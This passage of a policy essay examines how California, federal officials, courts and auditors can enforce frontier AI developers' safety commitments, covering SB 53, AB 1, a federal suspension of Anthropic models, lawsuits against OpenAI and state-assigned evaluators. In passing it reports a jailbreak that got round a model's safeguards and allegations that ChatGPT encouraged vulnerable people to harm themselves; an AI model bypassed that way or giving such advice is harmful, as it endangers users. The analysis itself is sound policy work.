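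An investigator in the attorney general's office can build much of a case from public documents. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have an outside test for biological risk done before every release, but the model card for a new release includes no such test. The investigator has to show only that the company didn't comply with its framework, not that the model is dangerous. Even a few weeks of reading would be a small part of a serious investigation.

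Vague promises are harder to enforce, as The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex showed. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also harder to enforce because, according to the September analysis, legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company wrongly called a risk "low", the attorney general would need to know what its staff believed at the time and what evidence they had. Emails and unpublished test results could show this, but a system card almost certainly couldn't.

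The Office of Emergency Services sees incident reports and internal-use summaries that the public doesn't. An official there could notice that a company had reported a worrying failure of a safeguard it described as reliable in its latest card. But the law restricts the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. According to the committee's analysis, officials may pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but the analysis doesn't mention the summaries. The officials best placed to spot a misleading public statement may therefore have trouble sharing the evidence with the officials who can sue over it.

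Neither office can use SB 53 to set a minimum safety standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that a federal law should give the government recourse against companies that fail to protect the public, and let agencies set and enforce standards. It also objects that California can't easily update the law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise which companies it covered. Under the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year and the legislature has to pass them.

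The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues is more favourable to SB 53, which it describes as a critical first step. But it finds that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate frontier models, and needs to ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents. It adds that the state has yet to decide how to triage that information. Triage would become more urgent under AB 1, because developers would have 24 hours to file a report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and early reports tend to be incomplete. The office receiving them would need staff on duty who can tell whether a warning is serious.

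California has begun to recruit specialists. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Public information doesn't show how many colleagues there share his expertise.

AB 1 would also let the office issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Under SB 53, the office can receive a report that a model is out of control but cannot order the developer to respond. The attorney general's sponsorship of AB 1 suggests that enforcement officials consider their current powers inadequate.

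### The federal suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The strongest action any government has taken against a frontier model apparently had little to do with published documents. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to the company, the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

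The law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a potential jailbreak of Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. People normally find a jailbreak by using a model, not by reading about it. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It is unclear who discovered the jailbreak or whether federal officials tested it themselves. Officials might also have consulted the system card, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it influenced them.

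A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order that also relied on private access. It set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and invited developers to let the government examine those models before release. Participation is voluntary. Officials who can test a model directly need the developer's description less, though a good card could help them decide what to examine. This arrangement is worse for the public, because outsiders can compare a card with a framework but can't check a decision based on secret tests.

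That August, OpenAI paused some internal work with its Astra model. The company said it had imposed the pause itself, after deciding that the model had reached a safety threshold for cyberattacks. In this case the developer's own thresholds mattered, though OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided whether it applied.

### Lawsuits that quote safety documents

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it adopted better safety measures. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, Hunt wrote that he wanted the company to carry out measures it had endorsed. These included spending 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research, as it had promised, and adopting the safeguards described in "Planning for AGI and Beyond", an OpenAI publication about AI that matches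 or exceeds human intelligence. The case doesn't directly test whether a court would enforce a safety framework, because that publication isn't OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI argued that Hunt had suffered no injury and was asking the court to settle questions of policy, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit that September. The judge ruled that Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff has to show three things:

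- an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent
- a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct
- a likelihood that the court's order would put it right

Hunt had described what AI "could" or "may" do to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture, which the judge found too speculative. His expertise in AI safety didn't give him a personal stake. He also hadn't explained how banning OpenAI from Hawaii would help if its competitors could keep operating there. The judge didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments, or whether those commitments were binding.

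The judge let Hunt rewrite four of his five claims. He filed a new complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI, and the judge told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025)). OpenAI repeated its argument that possible future harms were not an injury (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025)). The final outcome is unclear.

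The ruling shows a general problem with enforcing safety frameworks through private lawsuits. The frameworks address catastrophes that haven't happened and would affect almost everyone, but federal courts require an injury that is imminent and particular to the plaintiff. By the time a reader of a framework could meet that test, the catastrophe might have occurred. State courts can have looser rules, and Hunt argued that Hawaii's do, but he chose to sue in federal court and so had to meet the federal requirements.

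People who say an AI product has already harmed them don't face the same obstacle. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose are suing OpenAI over advice they allege ChatGPT gave him. Their claims have not been proven. Besides damages, they want the court to halt the company's health product until an independent party has evaluated it, so a lawsuit over one death could in principle lead to an outside safety review.

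A state can also sue without waiting for a catastrophe. On 1 June 2026 Florida accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT and creating a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and contrasts it with evidence that ChatGPT makes frequent errors and has encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves. Florida also argues that the OpenAI Foundation belongs in the case because it helps control the product by publishing the Model Specifications, which set out how OpenAI's models should behave. No court is known to have ruled on these claims.

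Hunt wanted to use the documents to have a court make OpenAI do what it had said, while Florida wants to use them to punish the company for statements the state alleges were untrue. Florida's legal theory seems easier to win with, since consumer protection law already covers misleading claims. Such lawsuits could also make developers more guarded, because the safest response is to promise less.

System cards could help the defence in cases like this. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. If a card gave the model's error rate, the company could say it had told the public. The state could reply that hardly any consumers open a system card, and the evidence from software licences would support that claim.

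### Auditors with internal access

The argument for putting auditors inside AI companies is that outsiders can't learn some things from published text. For example, METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from material the public couldn't see. An auditor with internal access could check the raw results, question the staff who ran the tests, and examine a model before the company starts using it internally.

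Illinois was the first state to pass an audit requirement. California took a smaller step in September 2026 with two laws. SB 813 sets standards for the "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and the other law creates a register of evaluators. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists SB 813 as taking its final form on 9 September. That month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

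AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would address the main weakness of METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which is that it depends on Anthropic's consent. An evaluator assigned by the state could report unfavorable findings without worrying that the company would replace it with a more lenient one.

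Companies most readily object to the cost. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extra requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself made a similar argument against state rules in 2025. But the size of the burden depends on where the threshold is. If a team of six evaluators costs $3 million a year, that would be 3 percent of the research budget of a company that only just qualifies under AB 1, and 0.03 percent for one that spends $10 billion. Staff time spent answering the evaluators' questions would add to this, as would any delay to a release, which could easily cost a leading developer more than the audit itself.

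Mowshowitz expects critics to say the California bills favour the biggest developers. He replies that the main restrictions apply only to those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. That reply seems right for AB 1 as it stands. Kimura's objection would become stronger if legislators later extended the same duties to smaller companies.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Evaluators with full access would see details of unreleased models and research methods that a competitor or a foreign government would pay a great deal for, and each additional person with access could leak them. Companies can limit this risk by keeping the evaluators on company hardware, as Anthropic does with METR's staff, but that doesn't settle what the evaluators may tell everyone else. If their findings went only to the state, the public would have to trust the officials as well as the auditors. A reasonable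 compromise would be to publish a short verdict with a list of the evidence behind it, including the evidence the evaluators can't discuss, which METR has already shown is possible.

Auditors also need a standard for what counts as a good audit. Accountants can check a company's books against rules shared across their profession, but a general-purpose model can do so many things that evaluators have to choose which dangers to test for and how much effort to put into testing. The experts Newsom appointed in September had to consider whether to set a standard for these audits. In July 2025 the Assembly committee had proposed delaying compulsory audits until 2030 so that the industry could grow. Illinois will start in 2028, and the incidents of 2026 make a long delay harder to defend, but audits that begin before there are enough competent auditors could give false reassurance.

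Finally, evaluators might grow too close to the companies they examine. State assignment would stop a developer from picking a friendly reviewer, but evaluators would still work beside its employees and might hope to join them. The later jobs of the Carnegie report's contributors show how small the field is: one has joined the California office that receives incident reports, one has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this implies that their work was biased. California could make evaluators wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they have audited, though this would probably deter some of the few people qualified to do the work.
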